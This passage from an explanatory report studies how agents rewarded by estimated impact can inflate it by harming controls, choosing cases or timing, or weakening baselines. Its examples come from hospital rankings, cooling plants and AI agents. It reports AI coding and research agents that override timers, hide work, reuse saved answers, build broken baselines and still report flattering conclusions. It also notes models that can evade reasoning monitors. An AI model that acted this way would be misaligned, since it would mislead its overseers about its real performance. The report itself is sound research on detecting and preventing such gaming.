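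They also prove that any reward that does not depend on untreated outcomes can lead to unlimited loss, except for trivial rewards under which nobody gets treatment. So a designer who drops the baseline to stop an agent from manipulating it brings back the original problem.

When a regulator ranks hospitals by total effect, a large hospital can outrank a better small one. Wang and colleagues show that the regulator can multiply each patient's effect by any positive weight based on the patient's recorded characteristics, for instance to make every hospital's mix of patients count as the same, and a hospital still gains by treating everyone who benefits. The proof assumes that the hospital has room for all of these patients. If it had too few beds, it would favor those with the largest weights.

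The zero in the table depends on an *unbiased* baseline, one that is right on average for every x. The regulator might obtain one from clinical trials or from untreated patients elsewhere, if the data include every kind of patient the hospital sees and the same characteristics predict the same untreated outcomes in both groups. Extra coding breaks the second condition, because patients with a given set of codes are now healthier than patients with the same codes were when the regulator made the estimate.

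### What the agent knows and the evaluator does not

Even an unbiased baseline can fail if the agent knows more about each case than the regulator does. Suppose two kinds of patient look identical in the records and are equally common. On a health scale, frail patients score −10 without treatment and 0 with it, while robust patients score 10 without treatment and only 1 with it. The regulator cannot tell them apart, so it uses a baseline of 0 for everyone, which is correct on average.

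Treating a frail patient improves health by 10 points, but the reward is 0 − 0 = 0. Treating a robust patient reduces health by 9 points and earns 1 − 0 = 1. A hospital that can tell the two kinds apart will treat only the robust ones. In the earlier example of the useless treatment, the hospital influenced the baseline by choosing which patients to leave untreated. Here it cannot influence the baseline, but it still earns reward for harmful treatment by choosing whom to treat. Preventing an agent from altering the baseline is therefore not enough to stop it from inflating its estimated impact when it chooses the cases.

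Wang and colleagues prove that the average loss per patient is at most 2γ, where γ is the average gap between the untreated outcome the hospital expects and the one the regulator predicts. In this example, γ is 10 and the loss is 9.5. They also show that for some populations the loss can be arbitrarily close to γ, so a better proof could at most halve the limit. If the regulator estimates the baseline from the hospital's own untreated patients, the limit depends on the *largest* gap between patients whose records look alike, because the hospital can choose which of them represents the rest.

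The American data have gaps of this kind. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* (2026) cites evidence that people who join Medicare Advantage are healthier than others in ways that diagnosis codes do not capture. Medicare Advantage's share of Medicare patients rose from 19% in 2007 to 54% in 2025, but unevenly across the country. Where many have joined, those left in traditional Medicare are sicker than their records suggest, so hospitals' baselines there are too demanding. Hospitals cannot easily move, but an AI agent that could choose where to work would have a reason to avoid those places.

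Giving the evaluator more covariates usually helps, but it can also make the problem worse. In the following invented example, the four kinds of patient are equally common, and the hospital can see who is frail but the regulator can't. The numbers are percentage chances of survival. The regulator either uses the overall untreated average of 60 as everyone's baseline, or uses separate averages of 40 for older patients and 80 for younger ones.

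| Patients | Untreated | Treated | True effect | Reward with one baseline | Reward with baselines by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, frail | 20 | 25 | 5 | −35 | −15 |
| Older, robust | 60 | 50 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Younger, frail | 70 | 85 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Younger, robust | 90 | 95 | 5 | 35 | 15 |

With a single baseline, the hospital treats only the younger patients, for a total benefit of 20. With baselines by age, it also treats the older robust patients, whom treatment harms, and the total benefit falls to 10. The age-based baselines have a smaller average error, 15 instead of 20, but they are 20 points too low for the older robust patients, for whom the single baseline happened to be exactly right.

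Wang and colleagues found the same effect in data on 7,264 stroke patients, again using a fitted model as the truth. When the regulator had all 20 covariates, a reward for the total effect led to an average benefit of 0.025 on their outcome scale. With no covariates, it led to a loss of 0.049, which is worse than treating nobody, and with only age and sex, the loss grew to 0.064. Giving the regulator the most informative covariates, fewer than half of the total, removed most of the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest judging each covariate by how much it narrows the gap in knowledge about untreated outcomes, and caution against splitting a measure by age just because age is available.

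An AI agent may have a larger advantage over the evaluator than a hospital does, because it might read the full text of every doctor's note while the evaluator's formula uses 30 diagnosis codes. The bound then gives little reassurance, because γ grows with what the agent can learn about untreated outcomes that the evaluator cannot.

### Choosing the controls or the formula

An agent that helps to evaluate its own work can inflate its estimated impact by choosing the comparison group after seeing the results, without interfering with patients or records. Suppose the cooling agent has no effect, so its buildings use an average of 100 units of energy, and use in each of the 50 control buildings varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 5. The agent proposes comparing its buildings with the five "most similar" controls, and defines similarity in a way that selects the five with the highest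 use. Those five average about 108.5, so the agent appears to have saved about 8.5 units per building.

Synthetic control was meant to limit this freedom by using a fixed procedure to weight the controls, based only on data from before the treatment. But someone must still decide which of that data the weighted average should match. In *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018) tested seven common choices, such as matching all the pre-treatment outcomes, the first half of them, those from odd-numbered periods, or their mean.

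They simulated data in which the treatment had no effect and judged significance with the usual placebo test. This test treats each control in turn as though it had received the treatment and measures the synthetic match's error after the treatment date relative to its error before. The result is significant at the 5% level if the unit that was actually treated ranks in the top 5% on this measure.

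With 12 earlier periods, the chance that at least one of the seven versions gave a false positive was as high as 14% at the 5% level and 25% at the 10% level. For seven unrelated tests at the 5% level, that chance would be 30%, so the versions' results overlap a good deal, but choosing among them can still raise the false positive rate well above 5%. With 400 earlier periods, the figures were still about 13% and 24%. Considering only versions that matched the past closely did not solve the problem either.

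Excluding the versions that use only a few past numbers, such as the mean, helped greatly when the record was long but less when it was short. Ferman and colleagues stress that their results do not show that researchers have searched in this way. A person might tire of searching or feel uneasy about it, whereas an AI agent could run all seven versions in seconds.

As with stopping at a lucky peak, the agent needs only a large estimate, not a significant one. If each of seven versions has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the highest estimate exceeds the truth on average by

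1.35 × σ × √(1 − ρ).

With σ = 4 units of energy and ρ = 0.75, the agent gains 2.7 units by reporting the best of the seven, almost half of what it would gain from better valve settings.

The agent's choice of treated units can also leave the evaluator without suitable controls. *Incentive-Aware Synthetic Control* (Ngo, Harris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service that wants to know whether a yearly subscription makes people watch more. Heavy viewers subscribe and light viewers pay as they go, so non-subscribers' viewing may reveal little about how much the subscribers would have watched without a subscription. The paper shows that synthetic control then has no valid basis for its estimate. A cooling agent could do the same by taking over every large office tower and leaving only small shops as controls. The baseline for the towers would then depend almost entirely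 on assumptions, which the agent might be allowed to propose.

Even the scale of measurement can decide the result. Earlier studies of the readmissions program had used patients with other illnesses, or hospitals outside the program, as controls, and both groups started with lower readmission rates than the targeted group. Suppose a general improvement cuts every rate by a tenth, from 20% to 18% in the targeted group and from 15% to 13.5% among the controls. Difference-in-differences would show that the program reduced readmissions by 0.5 points if the changes were measured in percentage points, but would show no effect if they were measured proportionally.

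When Ody and colleagues accounted for the different starting rates as well as the new claim form, the targeted group no longer improved significantly more than either set of controls. They concluded that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested. Measuring change in points and measuring it as a proportion are both standard, so an agent could defend whichever gave the larger number. Fixing the scale in advance would stop the agent from choosing it after seeing the results, but the evaluator would still have to judge whether the two groups would have changed by the same number of points or by the same proportion.

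## Do current AI agents manipulate what they are compared with?

The evidence so far has come mainly from people, firms and a battery controller. Direct evidence about AI agents built on language models dates mostly from 2025 and 2026, and comes from agents that speed up computer programs or do scientific research. In both kinds of work, the agent's result counts as good only in comparison with something else, such as an older program or a rival method.

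An agent can inflate its score in that comparison by falsifying its own result or by worsening the baseline it has to beat. It can also benefit from a baseline that was already weak. Only worsening the baseline is like harming the control buildings, but all three raise the score, and studies of cheating often count them together.

### Scoring a program by its speedup

GPUs are the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI systems. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 programming tasks, gives an AI model a reference program for a GPU and asks for a faster one that produces the same output. The usual score is

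speedup = reference time / agent's time.

The reference time is the baseline. The score is the reference time divided by the agent's own time, so doubling the reference time raises the score exactly as much as halving the agent's time. The logarithm of the score is the logarithm of the reference time minus the logarithm of the agent's time, which has the same form as C − T in the cooling example.

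In an invented example, a reference program takes 12 milliseconds at a fair setting and the agent's program takes 10.

| What happens | Recorded reference time (ms) | Recorded agent's time (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing improper | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| The agent hides half its work from the timer | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |
| The agent slows the reference | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |
| The benchmark runs the reference at a slow setting | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |

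The true speedup is 1.2 in every row. Someone who sees only a score of 2.4 cannot tell who inflated it, or whether anyone meant to.

### Agents mostly falsify their own side

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the KernelBench tasks by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for speedup. In their first version, 82 of the 250 programs it produced moved work to a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer did not record. This made the overall speedup appear to be 18-fold, although the calculations were no faster. Instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem, so Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for all the work to finish.

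Other programs delayed the calculation until the timer had stopped, shrank the problem, or returned saved answers. With defenses against these tricks in place, the average speedup was 3.12 and the median was 1.42. All of the tricks made the agent's own program look faster without changing the reference.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *SOL-ExecBench* when they gave AI agents 235 GPU problems drawn from 124 AI models. Automatic checks and an AI judge rejected 589 submissions (14.5%). The most common fault, in 259 submissions, was calculating with less precision than the task required. Another 134 overrode the functions that measure time, 100 hid work from the timer, and 67 reused saved answers.

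Overriding the timing functions comes closest to manipulating the comparison. The agents did this to report low times for their own programs, but the same method might just as easily make the reference look slow.

None of these studies reports an agent slowing or altering the reference program. This is only weak evidence that agents wouldn't do so, because they had little opportunity and an easier alternative. Lin and colleagues prepared the reference timings separately from the submitted code, and based their score partly on a physical limit of the hardware, which no agent can change. Falsifying its own time is also easier for an agent, because it writes every line of its own program but would have to reach outside that program to slow the reference. The speedup grows without limit as the agent's recorded time approaches zero, so an agent that can falsify that time doesn't need to touch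 the reference.

The agent in CUDA-L1 may have had more opportunity to slow the reference, because each round of testing ran the reference and the agent's program on the same GPU. When a speedup was above 3, or more than twice the previous best, Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on a second GPU. This would probably rule out a chance fluctuation, but a program that slowed the reference on the first GPU would probably also slow it on the second. Similarly, a change that takes sales from control users looks successful in every repeat of the same test.

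### When the reference was already slow

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that KernelBench itself overstated the performance of the AI systems it tested, because its reference programs multiplied matrices on the GPU's general-purpose circuits. Recent NVIDIA chips also have much faster circuits for this, which one line of code switches on with almost no loss of accuracy. That change made the reference programs more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems.

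Zhang and colleagues asked seven leading models for five programs per problem and kept the fastest correct one. They used the faster setting for the reference and checked correctness on hidden inputs that included larger, smaller and negative versions of the usual numbers. Under the old rules, GPT-5.5, the best of the seven, had an average speedup of 1.43, meaning its programs took about 30% less time than the reference. With both corrections, its average was 0.88, so its programs took about 14% more time. No model averaged above 1 at any of the three levels of difficulty.

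The two corrections address different faults, and Zhang and colleagues measured them separately:

| GPT-5.5's average speedup | Old rules | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden inputs) | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 (fair reference) | 0.85 |

The hidden inputs exposed programs that falsified the agent's own side of the comparison. One program by GPT-5.5 recorded a 374-fold speedup by skipping its calculation, which the usual test inputs happened to make unnecessary. For chains of operations, however, almost all of the inflation came from the slow reference, and the models had not made it slow. Even a program that only called NVIDIA's standard library with the faster circuits switched on would beat a reference that ran with them off.

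GPT-5.5 still beat the fair reference on 53% of the problems. It also averaged 1.63 on chains of operations in a number format for which the reference already used the faster circuits. So the model could make real improvements, but the old score mixed them with the benchmark's error.

CUDA-L1's results also depended on the choice of reference. KernelBench's reference programs are written in PyTorch, a toolkit that includes an automatic optimizer. When Li and colleagues turned on this optimizer for the reference, CUDA-L1's average speedup on the 50 tasks that consist of complete AI models fell from 2.96 to 1.98.

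A weak baseline can also distort what an agent learns. If changing one setting earns a large reward on every task dominated by matrix multiplication, training will reinforce changing that setting over finding better algorithms. The agent then learns to exploit the weak baseline without having changed the baseline itself.

### Agents that build both sides of the comparison

AI research agents have a much better opportunity to weaken the comparison, because they often write both a new method and the baseline it is supposed to beat. They decide how long to train each one and how carefully to tune it. This is like letting the AI system in the cooling example run the 50 control buildings too.

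Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 runs by such agents. They took 100 tasks from published research in seven fields and gave each to eight combinations of an AI model and the software that lets it act. Each agent planned a study, searched the literature, ran experiments, wrote a report and reviewed its own work. Another AI agent then checked each run's code, logs, data and reports for 45 kinds of failure. On 50 runs that human experts had also labeled, it agreed with them on 92% of the individual labels.

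In one run, an agent tested whether a simple model could beat a neural network at forecasting the load on heating and air-conditioning systems. It downloaded real data, trained both kinds of model, and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network had barely learned anything, explaining only 7.6% of the variation in the data. The agent itself noted that such networks typically explain more than 60%.

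The agent recognized the problem, writing in its own review that the central claim rested on "a baseline that is almost certainly broken" and that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable." It could have retrained the network or added a simple forecast as a second baseline, which Fei and colleagues describe as a one-line fix. It did neither, and the abstract opened with the 22.4% figure.

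A rough calculation indicates how much the broken baseline may have mattered. Take the error from always predicting the average load as 1, and suppose the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error, a common measure. Then

broken network's error = √(1 − 0.076) = 0.96,

simple model's error = 0.96 × (1 − 0.224) = 0.75,

working network's error = √(1 − 0.60) = 0.63.

A network that explained 60% of the variation would have beaten the simple model, and the headline would have been the wrong way round.

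This is the closest case in these studies to an agent worsening its own comparison, because the agent built the weak baseline itself. There is no sign that it meant to make the baseline weak, and Fei and colleagues found nothing dishonest in how it ran the experiment. But the agent noticed that the network had failed to train and still kept the flattering result.

Another run inflated an effect by a larger factor. An agent simulated the amount of free zinc in healthy and cancerous cells. It cited the correct normal range, about 10 to 100 picomolar (a unit of concentration), but never compared it with its simulated healthy cells, which had only 0.46. As a result, it reported that cancer raised zinc levels by a factor of 640 to 1,300. Fei and colleagues estimate that a realistic baseline would have given a factor of about 6 to 60.

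A weak baseline can also come from a lack of computing power. One agent tried to reproduce a published method that lets robots grasp objects, but shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of 139. Its version never succeeded, whereas the original succeeded 82–91% of the time, and the agent concluded that the idea behind the method was wrong. The agent was studying the method itself, but if it had used this weakened version as a baseline, almost any new method would have beaten it.

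In 82.5% of all 800 runs, the agent found a serious flaw during its review and delivered the uncorrected conclusion anyway. Fei and colleagues explain that the review only added more text, and nothing forced the agent to change its report in response. The 82.5% covers flaws of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often baselines were broken. Fei and colleagues' list of failures puts leaving out strong baselines in the same category as failing to test which parts of a method matter, and has no category for deliberately weakening a baseline.

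### Counting unfair comparisons

In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for misconduct. They collected 300 runs by six combinations of model and software, and used AI auditors to search each run for 14 types of violation. The auditors found 3,964 violations, in 299 of the 300 runs. In a separate set of 60 runs, the auditors found 83% of the violations that human experts had marked, and 87% of the auditors' findings matched one of these.

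Two of the 14 types can involve an unfair comparison. In *experiment design gaming*, an agent chooses the task, metric, data or baselines in advance so that the test favors the conclusion. In *outcome-dependent design change*, the agent alters the test after seeing the results. The auditors also asked whether the agent had implemented each baseline as defined in its source and given it a matching budget. An agent that trained its own method for a day and the baseline for an hour would fail that check.

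Siow and colleagues do not count unfair baselines separately, so their study shows only that these are a minority of the violations. Misreporting completed work and overstating its importance together made up 57.6% of all findings. The two design categories, which include unfair baselines, share the other 42.4% with ten more categories, such as invented citations and broken constraints.

Some comparisons were missing. One agent developed a method for generating text faster and compared its use of cached (stored) calculations with that of one rival method. The agent had no such measurement for another rival method, and had deleted a figure after recognizing that the figure had never been measured. In its conclusion, the agent still called the new method "the most cache-efficient among parallel decoders."

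Here too, agents often falsified their own side of the comparison. On tasks with an automatic score, 48.3% of runs either let test data shape the method or exploited the way the evaluator computed the score. The share was 88% on a set of machine-learning competition tasks. Siow and colleagues deliberately left the held-out answers accessible and told the agents not to use them in developing a method, so these rates describe agents that had an easy opportunity to cheat.

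### Doing worse on purpose

An agent that runs both arms of an experiment could weaken one by working less hard on it, which would leave no altered clock or reference program for an auditor to find. Neither study of research agents tested for this.

Suppose an agent compares two equally good methods but puts more effort into one. It scores 16 with the favored method and 10 with the other, so the favored method appears 60% better. The code for both might run correctly, and the logs might contain a plausible reason for each abandoned attempt.

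An evaluator who reads the agent's written reasoning may not always catch this manipulation. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. This finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it is evidence of ability rather than intent. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than its GPT-5.6 Sol model to violate security and safety restrictions.

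### Ability, frequency and intent

Agents have several of the abilities they would need to manipulate a comparison. They can interfere with timing, build a baseline that does not work and, when told to, evade monitors that read their reasoning. None of these studies shows an agent combining these abilities to worsen what it is compared with.

How often agents manipulate the comparison is harder to judge, because the published rates measure different things. The 82 programs in CUDA-L1 came from a model trained on the score they exploited. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues studied public competitions in which both people and coding agents could read the evaluation code. The share of cheating submissions fell from 3.45% (of 141,800) to 0.37% (of 40,998) after the organizers added new defenses. These figures include cheating by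 people and do not separate manipulation of the comparison from other kinds of cheating.

More optimization appears to make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares agents' gains on public tests with their gains on tasks the agents could not see. The share of cases in which the agent improved only on the public tests rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8% after 100. This share includes programs that overfitted the public tests by accident, so it does not measure how often agents cheat knowingly. But an evaluation that stops after a few steps may greatly underestimate how common the problem would be in a longer run.

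The evidence on whether agents intend to deceive is mixed. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that submitted a stored answer instead of running the required search, but disclosed this in its code comments. The agent with the broken neural network also wrote down exactly what was wrong. An agent trying to deceive its evaluator would have had reason to omit such statements.

Siow and colleagues also tested a monitor that warned agents about violations while they worked. It cut the average number of violations left at the end of a run from 14.9 to 9.4, and agents rarely ignored or rejected a warning that reached them. The violations therefore look more like carelessness, or a habit of overselling, than a determined effort to mislead.

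Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench are harder to explain as carelessness. Lin and colleagues found programs that contained ready-made machine code instead of readable source code, which let them bypass any review of the source.

As in the cooling example, training could encourage a worse comparison even if no one intended it. If the agent that forecast heating and cooling loads had received a reward proportional to its margin over the neural network, failing to train the network properly would have increased that reward just as much as sabotaging it.

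## Which ways of choosing and protecting a comparison group remove the incentive?

An agent can inflate its estimated impact by harming the control group, by choosing when to act, or by influencing the data used to predict its baseline. Most designs prevent only one or two of these. Each design also adds noise, bias or expense.

### Random assignment by someone else

Suppose an evaluator randomly chooses which of the 100 buildings the AI system will manage and on what day it will start. The agent then can't pick buildings that are about to improve or wait for an unusually bad day. The evaluator can also compare plain averages without covariates, so the agent gains nothing by altering covariate records. But after the assignment, the agent can still use the shared cooling plant to raise the controls' energy use, which increases its estimated impact exactly as before.

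Random assignment also leaves some buildings without help. If 50 buildings serve as controls, the owner gives up 50 × 6 = 300 units of savings a day. A smaller control group gives up less but makes the estimate noisier. When each building's daily use varies independently with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of one day's estimate (the typical size of its chance error) is

5 × √(1/m + 1/n)

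for m treated buildings and n controls. With 50 of each it is 1.0. With 90 treated buildings and 10 controls the owner gives up only 60 units a day, but the standard error rises to 1.7. Harming one control also becomes m/n = 9 times as effective as helping one treated building by the same amount.

Toulis, Parkes and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Experimental Design*, study another weakness, which appears when agents compete to win an experiment. Their main example is a company that randomly assigns customers to two marketing firms and gives a contract to whichever firm sells more. Each firm can run a different campaign during the test from the one it would run after winning the contract. In an invented case, the better firm reliably scores 10. The weaker firm's usual campaign averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1, so it wins about 2% of the time. A riskier campaign that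 averages 7 with a standard deviation of 3 would win about 16% of the time, so the weaker firm has a reason to run it even though it performs worse on average.

Toulis and colleagues prove that each firm will run its usual campaign if the evaluator can find a statistic that meets two conditions. The statistic must estimate the difference in quality between the firms, and its variance must change less with their choices than its average does. Such statistics are harder to find when one firm's actions affect the other's customers. An agent whose reward equals its estimated impact gains nothing from added variance, but the incentive to add variance returns if the designer gives a bonus for passing a threshold or deploys only the winner.

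### Clusters and buffer zones

Cluster randomization makes it harder for the agent to affect the comparison buildings. Suppose ten separate plants each serve ten of the 100 buildings, and the evaluator randomly assigns whole plants to the AI system or to the ordinary control system. If the agent moves load between buildings on the same plant, the load stays within the treated group, so moving it doesn't increase the agent's estimated impact.

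The price is noise, because buildings on the same plant tend to have good and bad days together. With k buildings in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between buildings in the same cluster, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

With k = 10 buildings per cluster and a within-cluster correlation of ρ = 0.2, assigning whole clusters multiplies the variance of the estimate by 2.8. An estimate from 100 buildings is then about as precise as one from 36 buildings assigned individually.

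In the Airbnb fee experiment, assigning groups of competing listings instead of individual listings shrank the estimated effect by at least a fifth, but some interference remained.

Clustering can help even when some effects still cross between clusters. The useless product ranking scored 8 against the better one's 6 because it moved sales away from controls. If only a share q of those moved sales still comes from controls under clustering, the useless ranking scores 8q and loses whenever q is below three quarters. This is less reassuring when an agent tries thousands of ideas than when a company tests a few, because the ideas the agent selects will tend to be those whose effects cross cluster boundaries.

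A buffer zone excludes some units, such as the buildings nearest the treated ones, from both groups. The agent then gains nothing by harming them, but the evaluator also stops measuring that harm. The remaining controls may also be too far away to have the same weather as the treated buildings.

### Switching the agent on and off

An evaluator can also switch the agent on and off in a single building and use the off periods as controls. Lasting differences between buildings then don't matter, and the agent cannot choose which days it runs if someone else sets the schedule. But the agent controls the building until each off period begins, so it can affect the conditions in which that period starts.

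Suppose the agent and the ordinary controller alternate daily, and the agent lets the building warm up slightly in the last hour of each of its days. This saves 5 units, but the ordinary controller uses 5 extra units the next day to cool the building down again. The agent's days average 95 units and the ordinary controller's days average 105. The estimated impact is 10 units, but the true saving is zero, just as when the agent moved load between buildings.

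Tossing a coin each morning reduces the inflation to 5. On half of its days the agent is followed by itself, and it gains nothing by leaving work for its own next day. The coin helps only because it produces fewer handovers. If each controller runs for L days at a time on average, the inflation is

10/L.

That gives 10 for daily alternation, 5 for a coin toss (where runs last two days on average) and 1.4 for weekly blocks. But a 90-day trial contains 45 pairs of single days and only six pairs of weeks, so weather affects the estimate more when blocks are longer.

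In the live cooling trials that DeepMind and Trane describe in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, the AI controller and the ordinary controller strictly alternated days. The AI controller's reward depended only on energy use, not on a comparison with the ordinary controller, so it had no reason to leave that controller a warm building. If the reward had been based on estimated impact, discarding the two hours after each handover, as the trials did, would not have been enough. If all 5 extra units fell within the discarded hours, the off days would average 100 again, but the agent's days would still average 95, so half of the inflation would remain. The evaluator could instead count those two hours toward the outgoing controller, which would bring the agent's days back to 100 and its estimated impact to zero.

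That repair works only for effects that fade within two hours, and some effects in a cooling plant last much longer. The researchers did not let the AI controller set the order in which the chillers start and stop, because that order could change only every few weeks. Temperature sensors also drifted during the trials, and the AI controller learned to correct for some of the drift. An agent rewarded for how much it outperforms a controller that cannot make this correction would gain if nobody recalibrated the sensors. Slow effects like these are hard to rule out with short trials, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the cooling trials as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

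### Forecasts frozen in advance

An agent-independent baseline replaces the control group with a value that the agent's actions can't change. The simplest is a forecast that the evaluator freezes before the agent starts. In the cooling example, the evaluator would fix the formula that predicts energy use from outdoor temperature and take the temperatures from a weather station that the agent can't reach. The agent would then have no controls to harm or covariates to alter.

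Frozen forecasts go out of date. According to the paper on the cooling trials, chillers lose capacity over months and years as scale, dirt and corrosion build up, then recover at once when someone cleans them. Suppose a building would use 100 units a month under its ordinary controls when the forecast is frozen, and wear adds half a unit each month. After a year the true baseline is 106, but the frozen forecast is still 100, so an agent that saves 6 units appears to save nothing.

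An error of this kind adds the same amount to the reward for every action on a given day, so it doesn't change which action gets the highest reward. But it matters when someone uses the estimate to decide whether to keep the agent. If the agent chooses which days count, the error also lets it inflate its estimated impact through timing again. For example, an agent that starts just after a cleaning, when every building uses less than the old formula predicts, gets credit for the difference without doing anything.

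The evaluator could refit the formula every year, but most of the recent data would come from days when the agent was in charge. Each real saving would then lower the agent's future baseline. An agent that plans ahead would have a reason to use more energy in the months used to set the next baseline, as the home battery in Honolulu did on ordinary evenings.

### Physical limits

SOL-ExecBench, the set of GPU problems on which agents overrode timing functions, compares programs with a physical limit, which does not change over time. The limit is the shortest time in which the hardware could finish each task, calculated from the number of arithmetic operations, the amount of data to move, and the chip's top speed at each. Lin and colleagues give a program 0.5 if it matches a fixed starting program and 1.0 if it reaches the limit. Their AI optimizer reached a median score of 0.732.

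No agent can make the limit slower, and a recorded time below it proves that the measurement is wrong. But the limit protects only the baseline, and agents still falsified their own recorded times. Comparing a result with a limit also measures how much improvement is still possible rather than the agent's impact. Few other fields have such a limit. Physics sets a minimum for the energy needed to cool a building on a given day, but the minimum number of deaths in a hospital is zero no matter how sick its patients are.

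### A reference that the evaluator runs

When the work is software, the evaluator can find out what would have happened without the agent by running the original code. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to improve the training algorithms in ten published research projects. An agent had four hours on one GPU to read the code, change it and test ideas against a proxy for the final score that took less compute. It then submitted only its source code. The evaluator used that code to train a model from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a program that the agent could not see. The evaluator also trained and scored a model with the original code in the same way, on the same hardware.

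The agent never modifies the reference, decides how long it trains or measures its running time. This prevents the problem seen with the research agent that forecast cooling loads, which trained the competing neural network so badly that the comparison was meaningless. It also makes failures visible. On a scale where 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1.0 is the best possible result, 124 of 290 attempts (43%) scored below 0.1, meaning they did worse than the original. The average score was 0.166.

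Protecting the reference took less compute than retraining the submissions. Eight of the ten tasks involve training, with each run taking at most 12 GPU-hours. Running the original code once for each of these tasks takes at most 8 × 12 = 96 GPU-hours, and every submission can share the result. Retraining the submissions from 29 combinations of model and settings takes up to 8 × 29 × 12 = 2,784 GPU-hours.

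Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, use a similar design for 18 machine-learning tasks. They list in advance the files an agent may edit, and they measure its final result on test data it never sees. Their score for a task is

max(0, agent's result − untouched baseline),

divided by the range of possible results. The floor at zero is harmless in a benchmark that only compares agents, but it would be risky as a training reward. A change that reliably gains 0.1 would earn 0.1. A gamble that gains or loses 0.3 with equal chances achieves nothing on average and would earn 0.15, because the floor hides the losses.

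A reference may be poor even if nobody has tampered with it. KernelBench's reference programs, for example, were slow enough to make every leading model look better than it was.

### Baselines from a separate builder

Someone other than the agent can therefore build the baseline, with instructions to make it strong. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had a language model do this for 36 prediction tasks from studies in leading science journals. Each study had proposed a new deep-learning method. The language model got the data but no pretrained models and no GPU, and its program had to finish within 30 minutes. Ellington and colleagues measured the result as

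baseline strength = (new baseline − trivial rule) / (published method − trivial rule),

where the trivial rule might be to predict the average every time. If the trivial rule scores 0.50, the published method 0.90 and the new baseline 0.88, the strength is 0.38/0.40 = 95%.

The median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the quick baseline equaled or beat the published method. Compared with the trivial rule alone, those methods would have appeared to be a large improvement. But 23 of the 180 baseline attempts produced no usable predictions, and six tasks had a median strength below 50%. In most cases, the task documents also included the published score, which gave the model a target to beat.

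A builder of this kind must have no stake in the agent's score. Ellington and colleagues' language model had none, but a copy of the agent might have one if its designers had trained both the agent and the copy to make the agent look good.

### Counting the controls' outcomes in the reward

The designer can keep the control group and charge the agent for what happens to it. Start from the usual cooling reward, C − T, and subtract λ times the controls' average use:

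reward = (1 − λ)C − T.

With λ = 1, the reward doesn't depend on the control group's energy use. With λ = 2, the reward is −(C + T). For two groups of 50, this equals the negative of the total energy use of all 100 buildings, divided by 50.

Better valve settings that cut use by 6 units in the treated buildings earn 6 for any λ. Moving 5 units from each treated building to a control earns 5(2 − λ), and wasting 7 units in each control earns 7(1 − λ). But hot weather that adds w units to every building's use changes the reward by −λw. The controls were included to cancel the effect of weather, and they do so fully only at λ = 0. If w varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 units, the weather adds noise with a standard deviation of 10λ to the daily reward.

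| Weight on controls (λ) | Better settings earn | Moving load earns | Wasting energy in controls earns | Standard deviation of one day's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | −7 | 20 |

Rewarding the agent for total savings removes the incentive to shift load, but it makes the reward 20 times as noisy. One day of data is enough to distinguish a saving of 6 from chance under the ordinary reward, while under the total the same saving takes about 45 days to reach two standard errors, and longer if hot days come in runs. An agent that learns by trial and error would learn very slowly from this reward.

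The designer can recover most of the precision by subtracting a frozen forecast based on the outdoor temperature. This is safe because the agent can't change the forecast. If the forecast reduces the unexplained variation from weather from 10 units per building to 1, the last figure in the table falls from 20 to about 2.2, and one day's saving again stands out. This follows the rule for difference rewards that the subtracted term must not depend on the agent's own action.

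A total that covers every day of a fixed period also prevents the agent from inflating its estimated impact by choosing when to act. If a building would have recovered from a bad day anyway, the recovery adds the same amount to the reward whether or not the agent acted. The total must still include everyone the agent affects and measure what they care about. Otherwise, the agent can save energy by letting the rooms get hot.

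### Medians and trimmed means

A designer who wants to keep the controls out of the total can use an average that is harder to move. If five control buildings use 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 units and the agent adds 50 units to the first, the mean rises from 100 to 110, but the median rises only to 101. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also rises only to 101. Adding more units to the same building changes neither the median nor the trimmed mean.

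Robust averages don't stop every manipulation. An agent that knows which building is in the middle can add one unit to it, from 100 to 101, and raise the median by a full unit. The same change raises the mean by only 0.2, so the agent gains five times as much from this small damage under the median as under the mean. An agent that uses the shared plant to add 5 units to every control raises the mean, the median and the trimmed mean by 5 alike. Robust averages therefore don't stop actions that affect many controls at once, which trial and error was already more likely to find.

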